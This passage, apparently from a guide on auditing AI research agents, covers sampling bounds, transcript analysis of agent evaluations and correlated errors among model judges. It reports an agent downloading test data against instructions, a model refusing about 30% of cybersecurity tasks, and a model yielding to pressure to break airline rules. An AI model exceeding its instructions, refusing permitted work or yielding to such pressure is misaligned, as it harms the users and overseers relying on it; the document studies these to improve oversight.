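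Human reviewers also found more errors when they had an audit agent. Queen and colleagues gave eight researchers an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. The four who could question an audit agent found 3.5 on average, so they still missed about 90%. The other four, who had the paper and code but were not allowed any AI tools, found 0.25. The difference could therefore reflect AI help in general rather than DiscoveryAgent's records.

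The audits also found mistakes. In one project, DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data against its instructions. The audit identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers restored the state from before that round and reran the work with tighter restrictions. In another project, DiscoveryAgent had treated all genes whose names begin with "CD" as one family. An audit that only compared the report with the records could have accepted this, because the agent had done the analysis as reported.

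### How many numbers to check by hand

A reviewer without time to check every number can check a random sample. Suppose a report has 500 numbers, and the reviewer traces 60 of them to the right calculation and finds no errors. If a proportion *p* of the numbers is wrong, the chance of this happening is about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.049

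If a reviewer checks a random sample of *n* numbers and finds no errors, they can be fairly confident that no more than about 3/*n* of all the numbers are wrong. About 60 checks without an error therefore give a bound of 5%, which still allows about 25 errors in 500 numbers. Lowering the bound to 1% takes about 300 checks.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample. If the reviewer notices only half of them, the bound rises to about 10%. The reviewer should draw the sample after the agent has finished the report and should not let the agent choose it.

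A random sample is as likely to include a minor figure in an appendix as a headline result. If a reviewer randomly checks 60 of 500 numbers, they will miss a single wrong headline number 88% of the time. The reviewer should therefore check every number on which a conclusion depends and sample only the rest.

### What the logs of the runs add

A score can be misleading even if the agent copied it correctly. To find out what produced it, a reader can check the run logs, or transcripts, which contain the agent's instructions, messages and tool calls.

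The UK AI Security Institute (2025), in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, studied 6,390 agent transcripts from nine unnamed models, which had each attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks ten times. One model refused to work in about 30% of its attempts. It apologized repeatedly, often through the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The success rate counted these refusals as failures, so it was a poor measure of whether the model could have solved the tasks.

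The institute first read a sample of failed attempts, then used programs to measure transcript length, count tool calls and search for phrases. The refusals were obvious from length alone because the affected transcripts all ran to about 800 messages. The counts also showed that two models set to high reasoning had hardly reasoned. Readers could not have learned this from a table of results, which would have listed both as reasoning models.

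To find less obvious behavior, the institute had GPT-4.1 search a subset of the transcripts for particular statements. Searching 90 long transcripts cost about £30 per statement, and at that rate searching all 6,390 would cost about £2,100 per statement. The institute only spot-checked GPT-4.1's labels, and it did not read a sample designed to put an upper bound on how common unnoticed faults could be.

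Logs can also reveal faults in the test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, examined a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline customers. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks to be faulty. In some, the expected answer broke the airline's rules. The share of tasks that an agent solved on all five attempts averaged 20.8% across thirteen agents, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded.

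These figures imply that the agents scored only about 1.6% on the tasks that Kirgis and colleagues removed. Impossible tasks would explain that score, but removing tasks that were merely hard would also raise the average, and the researchers had started by looking for tasks that almost every agent failed. An earlier review by researchers at Amazon agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50 tasks, which makes it unlikely that the removed tasks were merely hard.

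GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when customers pressed it to break the rules.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that using models to read logs does more than move the reliability problem, because looking for one specific behavior is easier than acting correctly over thousands of steps. Their results only partly support this. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 sound ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but flagged 9 sound ones. The models were good at narrowing the search, but people still had to decide which flagged tasks were faulty.

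### When a second model is an independent check

Asking a second model to check an analysis is easy, but it helps much less if both models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured this tendency in models that chose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always make errors on the same questions.

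If two models are each wrong with probability *p* and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two models are each wrong with probability *p* = 0.08, both are wrong 0.6% of the time when their errors are independent and 4.8% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the first model is wrong, the second would disagree with it 92% of the time if their errors were independent, but only about 40% of the time at this correlation.

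Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. A panel of *n* models with average correlation ρ provides about as much evidence as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent models. By this formula, Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and the three leading models to only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were equivalent to about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent.

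The leading models' errors were about as strongly correlated across companies as within one, so choosing a model from another company is not enough. Even a different kind of model may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two specialized decision models tended to err in the same places as language models. The errors of leading and weaker open-weight models were nearly uncorrelated (0.07), but the weaker models made more mistakes. As a result, a panel that mixed them was right 91.5% of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

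These studies tested judgments with only a few possible answers, so two models that were both wrong would often give the same answer. In a numeric analysis, two models that misread different cells will usually get different results, so agreement is good evidence against random misreading. It is much weaker evidence against a shared assumption. If the third training of run C crashed and left an accuracy of 0.000 in the example log, two models that both included that value would report the same wrong mean, 0.582.

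Agreement between models can be a limited check, as the audit of the airline benchmark shows. Of the 29 tasks that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged as faulty, at most 23 were. Discarding every task that both models flagged would have removed at least six sound ones.

A second model is a more independent check if it writes its own program from the raw data and the question, without seeing the first model's answer. If it sees the first program, it may accept the same filter or interpretation of a column. A critic that looks for misquoted cells does need to see the first model's working, because that is what it checks.

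A lab can measure how useful a second model is as a checker by giving it reports with known errors and counting how many errors it finds. These should include real mistakes by the first model, because planted errors may be easier to find than mistakes both models make.
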